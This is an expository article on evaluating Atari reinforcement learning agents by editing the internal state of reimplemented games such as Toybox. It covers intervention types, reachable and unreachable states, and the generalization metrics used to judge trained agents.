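# Testing Atari agents by intervening on reimplemented games such as Toybox

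## Atari agents, emulated games and why researchers rewrote them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Its researchers have long used video games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, as test problems. A modern computer can run these games at up to a hundred times normal speed, and together they make a hard and varied set of tasks. Since 2018, a few research groups have rewritten some of the games from scratch as programs whose internal variables an experimenter can edit. The experimenter pauses the game, moves the ball or removes an enemy, and lets a trained agent play on. The aim is to find out whether the agent has learned to play in general or only to cope with the particular sequence of situations it met in training. Researchers can't tell this from the agent's score in an ordinary game.

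### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on, here a game. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The transition function determines the next state from the current state and the action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

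Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so most methods also estimate the value of a state, meaning the future reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The Q-value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. An agent with correct Q-values for the best possible policy could always choose the best action by picking the one with the largest Q-value, without looking ahead. Real agents have only estimates, which an experimenter can compare with the reward the agent later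 collects.

### From pixels to joystick

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven Atari games. The network received the screen image, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and the list of available actions, but had no access to the game's internal variables. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

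Most later Atari agents process the picture in the same way. A preprocessing step converts each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84. It then stacks the four most recent frames into one input of 28,224 brightness values, because a single frame of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving. The network passes these values through layers of small pattern detectors that slide across the image, then through a layer that combines the results, and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a share of random moves that keep it exploring. It usually chooses an action only every fourth or fifth frame and repeats that action in between.

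To train the network, the algorithm compares its estimate for the action just taken with a slightly better-informed estimate, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. It then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, which makes them poor training material, so the algorithm stores many past steps and draws from them at random. Mnih and colleagues also counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 during training, so that the same settings would work across games. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

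The experiments in later sections use agents from five training algorithms:

- DQN, short for deep Q-network, is the method just described.
- A2C trains an "actor", which is the policy, alongside a "critic", which estimates the value of each state and so gives a baseline for judging the actor's choices; it is a variant of the method that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced.
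- ACKTR, from Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation*, is an actor-critic method that keeps each update within a limited "trust region" and uses an approximation of the objective's curvature to choose the update.
- PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, removes the incentive to change the policy by more than a small amount in one update.
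- Rainbow, by Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, is DQN with several separately published improvements combined in one agent.

### The emulator and its memory

Nearly all of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced as a common test bed in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. Stella runs the original game file, typically two to four kilobytes of code that once came on a cartridge. The ALE sends Stella one of 18 joystick actions, returns the screen to the agent, computes the reward from the change in score and reports when the game is over. Part of the ALE's appeal is that commercial developers wrote the games for human players, so researchers could not design the games to suit a favourite algorithm.

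The console's working memory holds 128 bytes. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that those bytes and the joystick input are enough to work out what the emulator will do next. The memory therefore holds most of what defines a game situation, such as where the ball is, which bricks still stand and how many lives remain. Such variables make up the latent state, which the game uses to draw the pixels. If an experimenter paints over a brick in the image, the agent's input changes, but the ball still bounces off the brick because the latent state is unchanged. Deleting the brick from the latent state changes both the image and the game.

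Editing the 128 bytes directly is difficult because they carry no labels and the games' source code is not available. Bellemare and colleagues had a related problem when they gave a learning agent the 1,024 bits of memory in place of the screen. The agent did no better overall than agents that worked from the image, and they concluded that the screen has structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits. Some features of a game are not in memory. In Kangaroo, for example, the positions of the ladders never enter the console's memory, according to *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026).

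The ALE has commands to save and restore the emulator's state. These can return a game to an earlier situation, which is useful for planning research, but they don't let researchers compose a new one. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, called the emulated games functionally black boxes and thought that testing claims about behaviour in them would take extensive reverse engineering. Others later did some of that work. HackAtari, a tool from 2024, alters ALE games by changing bytes in memory, though it can change only what is stored there.

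### Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders

Most of the early experiments use three games. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) chose them in *TOYBOX* because they cover different genres and readers would probably know them, though a footnote acknowledges that Amidar might be unfamiliar.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball up at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. The player loses one of five lives when the ball gets past the paddle. The player has two identical walls to clear, worth 432 points each, so a perfect score is 864. The fastest way to score is what players call tunnelling, which means clearing a whole column of bricks so that the ball can slip through the gap. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and removes many bricks before it comes down again.

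Amidar resembles Pac-Man but has simpler rules. The player moves along a grid of tracks and scores the first time they cross a segment, the stretch between two junctions, from end to end. This fills the segment, and the goal is to fill all 88. Five enemies travel the same tracks and kill the player on contact, but a jump button lets the player get past an enemy. Every game starts from the same positions, and nothing in it is random. Tosch and colleagues watched the enemies and concluded that they follow fixed loops, probably read from a stored table of positions, rather than chasing the player.

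In Space Invaders, the player controls a cannon that moves left and right along the ground. Aliens descend while shooting, and the player can shelter beneath three shields that stand between them and the cannon. The game ends when the player has no lives left or the aliens reach the ground.

### Skill and memorization

To guard against over-tuning, Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their algorithms' settings on five games and then applied the algorithms to fifty others. This split tests whether an algorithm generalizes, but not whether any single agent does, because on each of the fifty games the agent still trained for 5,000 episodes (complete games, in most cases) and was then evaluated on that same game.

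This matters more in Atari games than elsewhere because almost all of them are deterministic. The game starts in the same state every time, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. An agent could in principle score well by replaying a good sequence without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues built an algorithm, the Brute, that does nearly that. It treats every distinct history of play as a separate state, keeps a tree of the histories it has tried, and follows the best one so far, occasionally departing from it at random. Nothing it learns about one situation carries over to a similar one. After 50 million frames it scored 1,432 on Space Invaders, where DQN scored 673, and 6,909 on Asterix, where DQN scored 3,501. DQN scored higher on the other three games in the comparison, but a method that can't generalize between situations should not have come close.

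Machado and colleagues' remedy was a rule they named sticky actions. At every time step, the environment has a 25 percent chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. Under this rule, the Brute's score on Space Invaders fell to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same, at 687. The researchers saw sticky actions as a way to distinguish brittle memorization from a policy that responds to what is on the screen.

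Sticky actions can reveal whether an agent merely replays a memorized list of moves, and the results show that DQN does more than that. They don't test for a subtler kind of dependence, because they disturb the agent's timing but leave the board, the starting positions and the enemies' behavior unchanged. An Amidar agent might respond to the screen and still have learned the enemies' schedule instead of a general tendency to avoid enemies. The two look alike in the normal game because the enemies always follow that schedule, so only a game in which they depart from it could separate them.

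Foley and colleagues concede that if an agent will only ever run in the game it trained in, it may as well fit that game as tightly as it can. They object to larger conclusions. For example, researchers who had watched DQN play Breakout suggested that it had learned to dig tunnels as a strategy, but the ALE offered no practical way to test whether it had.

### The rewritten games

The first of the new simulators, Intervenidar, came out in December 2018. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) described it in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a version of Amidar with editable enemies, track segments and positions. The team came from David Jensen's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and from Brown University. In the same month, Jensen, Emma Tosch and Kaleigh Clary at Amherst, with John Foley of Smith College, presented Toybox, a growing collection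 of rewritten Atari games, along with tests of agents on Breakout. A fuller account in 2019 covered Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Toybox stores each game's latent state under readable names, and an experimenter can export that state at any moment, change it and resume play.

Others had rewritten Atari games before Toybox. The Toybox paper cites a 2017 project that built variants of Breakout, and it says that earlier editable systems mostly served to give agents more variety during training. The Amherst group wanted to examine agents that had finished training. It had reason to copy existing games rather than invent convenient new ones, because a faithful copy keeps the rules that outsiders designed and lets researchers compare their results with years of published work on the ALE. Both benefits depend on how good the copy is, since an agent in Toybox is no longer playing the original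 game file.

In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues described the ALE as still the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning. Their JAXtari, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, is a rewrite of 45 Atari games that runs on graphics processors and includes a library of ready-made alterations. Breakout has eight, including one that makes the ball drift to the right, and Space Invaders has six, including a separate one for removing each shield. JAXtari also includes Amidar, but Delfosse and colleagues list no alterations for it yet.

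## What it means to intervene on a game

An experimenter who removes a shield from Space Invaders and lets a trained agent play on has intervened on the game. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) defines an intervention as a change to one or more of the environment's variables at a single time step, made so that the change persists in later states and the experimenter can measure the agent's response. The changed variable doesn't have to keep its new value. A deleted shield stays deleted, but a ball moved to the left flies on from its new position. The change persists because nothing restores the old state, and every later state follows from the edited one by the game's usual rules.

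### Image, actions and reward

Researchers who experiment with Atari games usually intervene on the image the agent receives, the actions it takes or the reward. Tosch and colleagues mark these places on the standard diagram of an agent and its environment, then add an arrow to the environment itself. They say that Toybox makes this kind of intervention possible, but that researchers don't typically consider it.

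Some tests change only the image the agent sees, not the state of the game. Researchers have put real-world footage behind Atari games to see whether agents can cope with the distraction, leaving the ball and bricks where they were. Adversarial attacks also alter the image, adjusting pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the network picks a different action. Witty and colleagues distinguish their own edits from such attacks because their edits change the game's state as well as what the agent sees, and because they did not search for the most damaging edits.

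Changes to the agent's actions include the sticky actions described in the previous section, and random moves or human play before the agent takes over. These changes can only produce game states that some sequence of moves can reach. They also alter several things at once. After twenty random moves in Amidar, the player and the enemies have moved, and an extra segment may be filled. If the agent then plays badly, an experimenter can't tell which difference is responsible. Witty and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting a simulator in which they can change one component of the latent state and hold the rest fixed.

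Changes to the reward matter during training. One research group split the reward into parts to make some hard Atari games easier for agents to learn. After training, the agents described earlier choose their actions from the image alone, so a new reward rule would not change how they play.

### The causal diagram

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use a causal diagram to show what sets an edit to the state apart from an edit to the image. In such a diagram, an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the first is then a "parent" of the second. For one frame of an Atari game the diagram is a chain:

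game state → pixels → network outputs → action

A function $F$, the game's drawing routine, turns the state into pixels. The network turns the pixels into a number for each action, and the agent uses those numbers to choose an action. The fuller version for Breakout splits the game state into its separate variables. It also gives the network two outputs, the action numbers and an estimate of the state's value, because the agent is an A2C agent.

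The chain covers a single frame. To follow the game into the next one, write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $T$ for the transition function:

$$p = F(s), \qquad a = \pi(p), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = T(s, a)$$

If the experimenter replaces the state $s$ with an edited state $s'$, the game draws $F(s')$, the agent responds to that image, and the next state is $T(s', a)$. This changes the input to the chain but none of its functions. If the experimenter instead leaves $s$ alone and applies a change $M$ to the image, the agent receives $M(F(s))$. The next state is still $T(s, a)$, computed from a situation that the agent's image no longer shows. The pixels now depend on the experimenter as well as on the game.

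An edit may also produce an image that the game could never draw. Atrey and colleagues studied saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output. To make one, researchers simulate the absence of something on the screen by blurring a patch, covering it with grey, or painting over an object in the background colour, and then record how much the network's output changes. But no state of Breakout contains a blurred patch, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such images may not be well defined. If a grey square over the ball changes the chosen action, the cause could be the missing ball or the unfamiliar square.

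The main advantage of editing the game state instead of the pixels is that play can continue from the edit. For a single frame, both methods can give the same result. An agent responds only to what is on the screen, so if an experimenter painted exactly the image that $F$ would draw for the edited state, the network would give the same output. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge this about an experiment in which they shifted Breakout's bricks sideways in the game state. They say that someone without an editable game could have produced the same images by manipulating pixels, with more trouble. But if play continues, an experimenter editing pixels has to work out for each frame where the ball would bounce off the painted wall, which bricks it would remove and what the score would then be, which soon amounts to writing a simulator.

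Editing the state can also give the agent an unfamiliar kind of input. Just after a mid-game edit, the agent's stack of four frames holds three from before the change and one from after it, so an object that the experimenter has moved seems to jump. $F$ rendered each frame correctly, but $T$ would not have produced that sequence. The mismatch disappears after a few frames. Witty and colleagues avoided it by altering the board before play began.

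### Kinds of change

Witty and colleagues divide interventions on latent state into existential ones, which add or remove an entity, and parameterized ones, which change a property of an existing entity. They used both kinds on Amidar. Their existential interventions removed between one and four of the five enemies, chosen at random, or added a new vertical track segment at a random place. Their parameterized interventions shifted one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its path or marked between one and four track segments as already filled. They kept all of these changes small, and they advise experimenters to choose the type and size of an intervention according to the variation they expect an agent to encounter in use.

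This division describes what the experimenter does to the program. Atrey and colleagues classify changes by what they do to the meaning of the scene:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | unchanged | unchanged | Noise added to an image to mislead a network |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | unchanged | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
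| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | Moving the player to a new position |

The term "fat-hand" comes from the literature on causal modelling. It describes an intervention that is meant to change one factor but also changes other relevant ones, as a thick finger might press two keys at once.

Semantics-preserving interventions are useful because we can predict from a claim about an agent how it should respond to them. Suppose someone claims that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. Mirroring the brick pattern moves the tunnel to the other side of the screen, so the agent should aim there instead. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong or at least too broad. Avery and colleagues made an even slighter change when they turned the shields in Space Invaders upside down, which alters the pixels but not how much protection the shields give.

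Whether a change preserves the semantics or counts as fat-hand depends on the concept under test. Mirroring the bricks preserves the truth of "there is a tunnel in the wall" but not of "there is a tunnel on the right". An edit can therefore be placed in the table only after the experimenter has said which claim it is meant to test.

Both classifications take the rules of the game as given. An experimenter with access to the program can also change the rules, for example by making the ball bounce differently, which alters the transition function. Witty and colleagues treat this as a matter of transfer learning, the study of how well training on one task carries over to another. They reason that after a change of state, an agent can return to situations it knows from training, where what it learned still holds. For example, a Breakout ball launched at an odd angle may soon be on an ordinary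 course. But if the ball bounces differently, the best move on a familiar screen may change. New rules change the best attainable Q-values, so even an agent whose estimates were perfect in the old game could be wrong in the new one. When Witty and colleagues changed the enemies' movement rules, they retrained the later layers of each network under the new rules before judging the results.

### Cases that strain the categories

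Atrey and colleagues use moving the player as their example of a fat-hand intervention. Yet Witty and colleagues start the player on a random tile in one of their controlled tests on Amidar. The two papers come from the same research group and share two authors, Akanksha Atrey and David Jensen.

Moving the player changes a single component in the program, the player's position, so it meets Witty and colleagues' standard for a controlled experiment. It also leaves the player nearer to some enemies and further from others, with different unfilled segments close by, and perhaps approaching a junction from the other side. If an experimenter wants to know whether an agent can play Amidar from anywhere on the board, the test is fair, because these differences are part of being somewhere else. But the move can't show whether the agent reacts to a nearby enemy, because it changes the distance to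 all five enemies and much else. To answer that kind of question, Atrey and colleagues left the player alone and moved the enemies.

Witty and colleagues also kept the agent from starting a game already touching an enemy. They allowed only unoccupied starting tiles with at least one tile between the player and any enemy. This rule reduces the side effects of changing the starting position, but a start two tiles from an enemy is still more dangerous than the usual one.

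In Amidar, putting an enemy in an agent's path to test whether the agent avoids it may not work. Tosch and colleagues point out that this achieves nothing if enemies read their positions from a stored table, as they apparently do in the original game, because the enemy "teleports" to the next position in the table on the next frame. The edit is a legitimate change to the state, but it fails the condition that later states keep it. Witty and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting an enemy along its own path, so that it still followed its schedule, only early or late.

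To put enemies in arbitrary places and have them keep moving from there, Tosch and colleagues had to replace the table with rules that compute an enemy's next position from its current one. They wrote three such rules. In one, the enemies turn at random until they see the player and then give chase. This changes the transition function, so it is a transfer problem in Witty and colleagues' classification. Tosch and colleagues ran trained agents in it without retraining them. They tested each rule twice, once with the enemies in their usual starting places and once with the enemies crowded around the player, which separates the effect of the new rule from the effect of the new positions. A low score under a new rule is evidence that the agent's skill depended on the old pattern of movement. It doesn't show that a better agent would have scored well, because enemies that chase the player also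 make the game harder.

The line between state and rules isn't always sharp, and it depends partly on how the programmer wrote the game. Avery and colleagues mostly moved or removed existing objects and tried to avoid fundamental changes to what they call the "physics" of the games, but their list for Breakout includes changes to the paddle's width and speed. Making the paddle faster seems to change the rules, because the same push on the joystick from the same position leads to a different next state. Yet if the program stores the speed as a variable, an experimenter can edit it exactly as they would edit the ball's position, and the formal definition of an intervention covers both edits.

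Witty and colleagues' reason for making this distinction is more helpful here than the distinction itself. After the experimenter moves the ball, the agent can return to conditions in which its training applies, but it can't do so while the paddle is set to move faster.

Repeated edits further blur the distinction between changing a game's state and changing its rules. In one experiment on Amidar, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. Each edit changes only the score, but freezing it in effect removes the rule that it rises when the player fills a segment. Delfosse and colleagues' JAXtari has separate mechanisms for changing rules before a game is built and for changing the state after every step, but the second can also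 produce what amounts to a new rule.

Removing objects from a game can lower the maximum score, because many objects are worth points. Breakout's wall has 18 columns, each worth 24 of its 432 points, so an agent that faces a wall with one column missing can play perfectly and still score 24 points less. Avery and colleagues note that the maximum score also changes when they remove enemies from Space Invaders or add and remove stretches of corridor in Amidar. In Space Invaders, removing aliens also makes the game safer, because there are fewer shots, and they come from different places. The agent's score then reflects both the reduced danger and the loss of available points.

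Researchers have handled this problem in two ways. Foley and colleagues measured how long a Breakout agent took to hit a particular brick, and Avery and colleagues compared the actions that agents chose. Neither measure depends on how many points remain. Witty and colleagues used total reward, but they also trained new agents on each kind of altered board to find out how much reward was attainable there.

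The size of a drop in score can sometimes rule out an explanation. An Amidar agent that starts with one segment already filled can't earn the points for that segment, but it is otherwise at least as close to completing the level as before. If its score falls by much more than the segment was worth, the missing points can't explain the drop.

### How Toybox edits a game

The rules of each Toybox game are written in Rust, a fast compiled language. The Rust code has a shared core for colours, drawing and simple physics, a separate simulator for each game, and a C interface that lets other languages call it. Researchers work in Python, using an interface that imitates the ALE's, so code that trains an agent on the original Breakout can also train one on Toybox's version. Toybox stores the bricks, the board and the formation of the aliens as data because Tosch and colleagues wanted experimenters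 to be able to change them without recompiling the game or knowing Rust.

Every Toybox game has two main data structures. Config holds what the game needs at the start of an episode and would not normally change during it. State holds what may change from one frame to the next. Some quantities belong in both, because the game needs their initial values as well as their current ones. *Developing New Games*, Toybox's guide for programmers, explains that the full State has two parts. The first has the same layout as Config and contains the initial values, which the game uses to start and restart. The second, StateCore, is a snapshot of the current frame and has its own copy of any initial value that play can alter.

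An edit in the middle of a game takes four steps:

1. Pause the game. It advances only when the Python program sends an action, so the experimenter just holds back the next one.
2. Export the state. Toybox converts it to JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a name, and Python can read this as ordinary lists and dictionaries.
3. Change the values of interest and leave the others as they are. An experimenter might delete all but one brick, or turn the direction in which the ball is about to fly.
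4. Send the text back and resume. Toybox builds a new snapshot from it, attaches a copy of the existing configuration, and continues from there when the next action arrives.

In practice, leaving $F$ intact means that the game draws the edited state with the same code it uses for any other state.

At least in the guide's template, the function that reads the text back in checks only that the text fits the expected structure. It gives an error if there is a word where the game needs a number, but it would accept a ball in the middle of a brick, so the experimenter has to judge whether a situation makes sense. Researchers can also use the export to read the state without changing it, as Tosch and colleagues did to track where a Space Invaders agent spent its time. Each of their experiments took fewer than 200 lines of code beyond what was needed to load the agents.

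### Replacing Amidar's enemies

Tosch and colleagues published part of the code for their test with enemies that chase the player. The version below is a shortened adaptation:

```python
config = toybox.get_config_json()
config["enemies"] = [
    {"EnemyTargetPlayer": {"player_seen": None,
                           "start": tile,
                           "dir": "Right",
                           "start_dir": "Right"}}
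    for tile in starts
]
toybox.write_config_json(config)
obs = env.reset()
```

The first line fetches the game's Config and stores it as `config`, a collection of named entries. The `enemies` entry is a list that describes each enemy.

The next statement replaces that list with a new one. `starts` is a list of five tiles that the experimenter has prepared, and the last line inside the brackets creates one enemy for each. The label `EnemyTargetPlayer` selects the chasing rule, so the experimenter can change how an enemy moves by changing its label. The remaining entries place the enemy on its tile, make it face right, and set `player_seen` to `None`, Python's word for an empty value, because the enemy has not yet seen the player.

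At this point the edit exists only in Python, and the game still has its old enemies. The call to `write_config_json` sends the altered configuration back to Toybox. The final line starts a new game with that configuration and stores the first screen image as `obs`, short for observation.

In the published code, a loop then runs the agent for 30 trials. At each step, the agent receives the current image and picks an action, the game advances, and the program logs a record of the game. A trial ends when the player dies or reaches a maximum number of steps. The loop discards the reward the game returns at each step because the log already has what the researchers need.

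The code changes Config and restarts the game, so the new enemies always start on a fresh board. To start them on a half-filled board, an experimenter would also have to edit the State, which holds what changes during play, including which segments are filled.

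## States an agent has visited, could have visited and could never reach

An experimenter who can edit a game has to decide which situations make a fair test of the agent. In most of machine learning this is routine. Researchers set aside a random portion of their examples, such as labelled photographs, before training, and test the finished model on that portion. The model has never seen these examples, but they come from the same source as the training examples, so its accuracy on them is a good guide to its accuracy on further examples from that source.

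### Why a held-out test set doesn't carry over

A reinforcement learning agent generates its training data by playing. If an Amidar agent learns early on to stay on the left side of the board, most of its later data will come from that side. Witty and colleagues considered holding back a tenth of the recorded steps to test the agent, but rejected this because it only tests how well the agent uses data it has already collected. Most of the held-back steps would also come from the left side, so an agent that can play only a small part of the game could pass.

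An agent that keeps to the same routes can also learn to rely on cues that work only on those routes. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it with a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal earns +1, the wrong one −1, and each step −0.1. Once the agent has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can forget the colour without losing reward. The researchers then added ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer pick the correct goal, although they could have walked to the same squares in the original maze. Testing on a held-out sample of the agents' own steps would not have exposed this, because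 location and signal always match on those steps.

Witty and colleagues therefore classify a state by whether the trained agent would reach it, only another agent could, or no agent could, regardless of which states came up in training. An evaluator then needs the training environment but not the training record, which a company that sells trained agents might not release.

### The three sets of states

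Let $S$ be the set of all valid states, $S_0$ the possible starting states, $\pi$ the trained agent's policy and $\alpha$ a small positive number.

- On-policy states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those the agent meets with probability greater than $\alpha$ when it follows $\pi$ from a starting state.
- Off-policy states, $S_{\text{off}}$, are those that some other policy would meet with probability greater than $\alpha$, but $\pi$ would not. Together with the on-policy states they make up $S_{\text{reachable}}$.
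- Unreachable states, $S_{\text{unreachable}}$, are the rest of $S$.

Suppose a trained Amidar agent always begins by filling the left edge of the board. A board with only the left edge filled is then on-policy, and one with only the right edge filled is off-policy. The opening position with one segment already filled is unreachable, because every game opens on an empty board.

The threshold $\alpha$ keeps states that arise only by rare chance out of the first two sets, which matters in games with randomness. It doesn't change which states are reachable in a deterministic game such as Amidar, because if any sequence of moves leads to a state, a policy that plays those moves reaches it with certainty. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes reachable from unreachable states but uses no threshold, counting a state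 as reachable if some policy has any chance of encountering it during training.

$S$ contains only states for which the transition function is defined. Neither a screen of random pixels nor a Breakout screen is a state of Amidar, so an agent's response to either is no evidence about how well it generalizes in Amidar. Witty and colleagues note that a researcher would need a transition function covering all Atari games to show that an agent generalizes across them.

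### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

Each set of states has its own definition of good performance. A hat marks the agent's estimate, a star marks the best value any policy could achieve, and $v_\pi$ and $q_\pi$ are the agent's actual expected returns.

An agent has high repetition performance, $G_R$, if for every state $s$ in $S_{\text{on}}$

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

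It has high interpolation performance, $G_I$, if for every state $s$ in $S_{\text{off}}$ and every action $a$

$$|\hat q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

High extrapolation performance, $G_E$, requires the same two conditions as interpolation for every state in $S_{\text{unreachable}}$.

The first condition in each definition requires the agent's forecast to be accurate to within $\delta$, and the second requires its play to be within $\beta$ of the best possible. The second and third definitions use Q-values and cover every action, so they also require the agent to forecast the results of moves it wouldn't choose and to play well after making them.

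The terms interpolation and extrapolation come from prediction problems, where they mean estimating between known data points and beyond them. Witty and colleagues observe that much of the field has implicitly judged agents by repetition, the weakest of the three, because testing a policy in the environment where it trained measures only repetition.

Under these definitions, an agent fails if it performs badly in even one of the states covered. A large game has too many states to test them all, so researchers can only sample states and report averages. These results may show that an agent falls short of a definition, but not that it meets one.

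### Measuring the forecast and the play

Witty and colleagues use one measure for each condition. Value estimate error (VEE) is the agent's forecast minus the return it actually obtains, and total accumulated reward (TAR) is the reward it collects from a state onward, without discounting:

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s), \qquad \text{TAR}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} R(s_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

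Here $R$ is the reward for arriving in a state. An agent that expects a return of 12 and gets 3 has a VEE of 9, so a positive VEE means the agent overestimated its return.

TAR is limited as a measure on its own because it depends on how good the starting situation was. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where a player can win 21 points in a full game but not from a position late in the game. In Amidar, a player trapped between two enemies may collect nothing however well it plays. VEE is still informative in such a hopeless position, because an agent that evaluates its position correctly should predict a return near zero.

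VEE alone doesn't show whether an agent plays well. An agent that stands still and expects no reward plays uselessly but has a VEE of zero. VEE can also be positive in one state and negative in another, so large errors may cancel in an average. Measuring VEE requires access to the agent's value estimates, whereas anyone who can watch an agent play can measure its TAR.

An agent's performance can improve while its value estimates become less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, then tested them on layouts they had not seen. Adding random moves to an agent's stored training data slightly improved its results on the new layouts, but made its value estimates less accurate on average across the training layouts. The researchers measured error against the best attainable value, not the agent's own return, so their measure is not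 quite VEE, but the result is a reason not to use accuracy or performance as a stand-in for the other.

### A lookup table that passes two of the definitions

Witty and colleagues illustrate the three sets with a GridWorld, a standard toy problem in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid. The grid has a fixed starting square, a wall and a goal worth +1. Each move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally up or down. After $k$ moves it is therefore $k$ columns to the right of the start and at most $k$ rows above or below it. The agent can never reach the upper left and lower left corners, which lie outside this range, or a patch that the wall blocks off. However, an agent placed in the upper left corner could still get to the goal.

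The agent in this example uses a table instead of a neural network. The table has a separate Q-value for each move from each square, and the agent corrects an entry only after making that move from that square. If it explores enough, it will try every move from every reachable square, and those entries will approach their correct values. It then passes repetition and interpolation for any $\delta$ and $\beta$, however small. Yet most people would not say it generalizes, because it had to learn each square separately.

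The upper left corner shows the difference. Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0 and the corner is ten moves from the goal. The agent has never been there, so its entries for the corner are all still 0 and it has no reason to prefer one move to another. Its arbitrary moves may happen to bring it into the wedge, where the table is correct and the agent can follow it to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return from the corner is then $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. Its estimate was 0, so even with this luck it fails the extrapolation test for any $\delta$ below 0.91. A square with no route to the goal could not reveal this failure, because its correct value is 0, the same as its initial entry.

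Weltevrede and colleagues agree that "generalization" may be the wrong word for success in reachable states, because a policy completely overfitted to those states would score perfectly. The earlier *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent can respond correctly in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones.

Off-policy tests can still be useful in games larger than the one in this example. An agent can visit every square of a small grid, but Amidar's 88 segments alone have $2^{88}$ combinations of filled and unfilled, about $3 \times 10^{26}$. Only some of these can arise in play, but they are still far too many to visit. An Amidar agent that plays well in a wide sample of off-policy states must therefore be generalizing somehow. However, agents make random moves during training, so an evaluator without the training record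 can't rule out that the agent visited the states in the test. Testing on unreachable states avoids this problem because the agent can't have visited them during training.

### Producing off-policy states

An experimenter produces an off-policy state by letting something other than the trained policy choose some of the moves before the agent takes over. This doesn't require an editable game.

The simplest method is to add random moves. Witty and colleagues call their version $k$ off-policy actions, or $k$-OPA. The agent plays normally for $n$ steps, makes $k$ random moves, and then resumes normal play. They used $k = 10$ and $k = 20$, with $n$ ranging from 100 to 900 in steps of 100. The experimenter has to check that the random moves don't end the game before the test begins. The moves may also cancel out and leave the agent roughly where it was.

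Human starts, which begin the agent's game from a state a person reached, test it further from the states it reaches itself. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced the method. It took 100 random states from a professional player's games of each Atari title, started the agent from each one, and counted only the points the agent scored from there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adopted the test because an agent that always starts a deterministic game from the same point might memorize a sequence of actions. For Amidar, Witty and colleagues had four people play 30 games each and took states from 75 of the longer games. They point out that people may play for novelty or entertainment instead of score, which could lead them to states no reward-seeking agent would reach.

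Machado and colleagues have reservations about the method because it is hard to find starting points that are meaningful and free of the researcher's bias. The game also remains deterministic after the start, so a memorizing algorithm like the Brute can still do well.

Witty and colleagues' third method, agent swaps, starts the agent being tested partway through another trained agent's game. It needs no human players, so it should be easier to use at scale. They used five agents with different networks or training. When one of the five was being tested, the other four supplied the states. They chose agents whose policies they believed would differ enough, but warn that the difference may be hard to measure. If two agents play alike, a swap starts the tested agent in states similar to those it reaches on its own.

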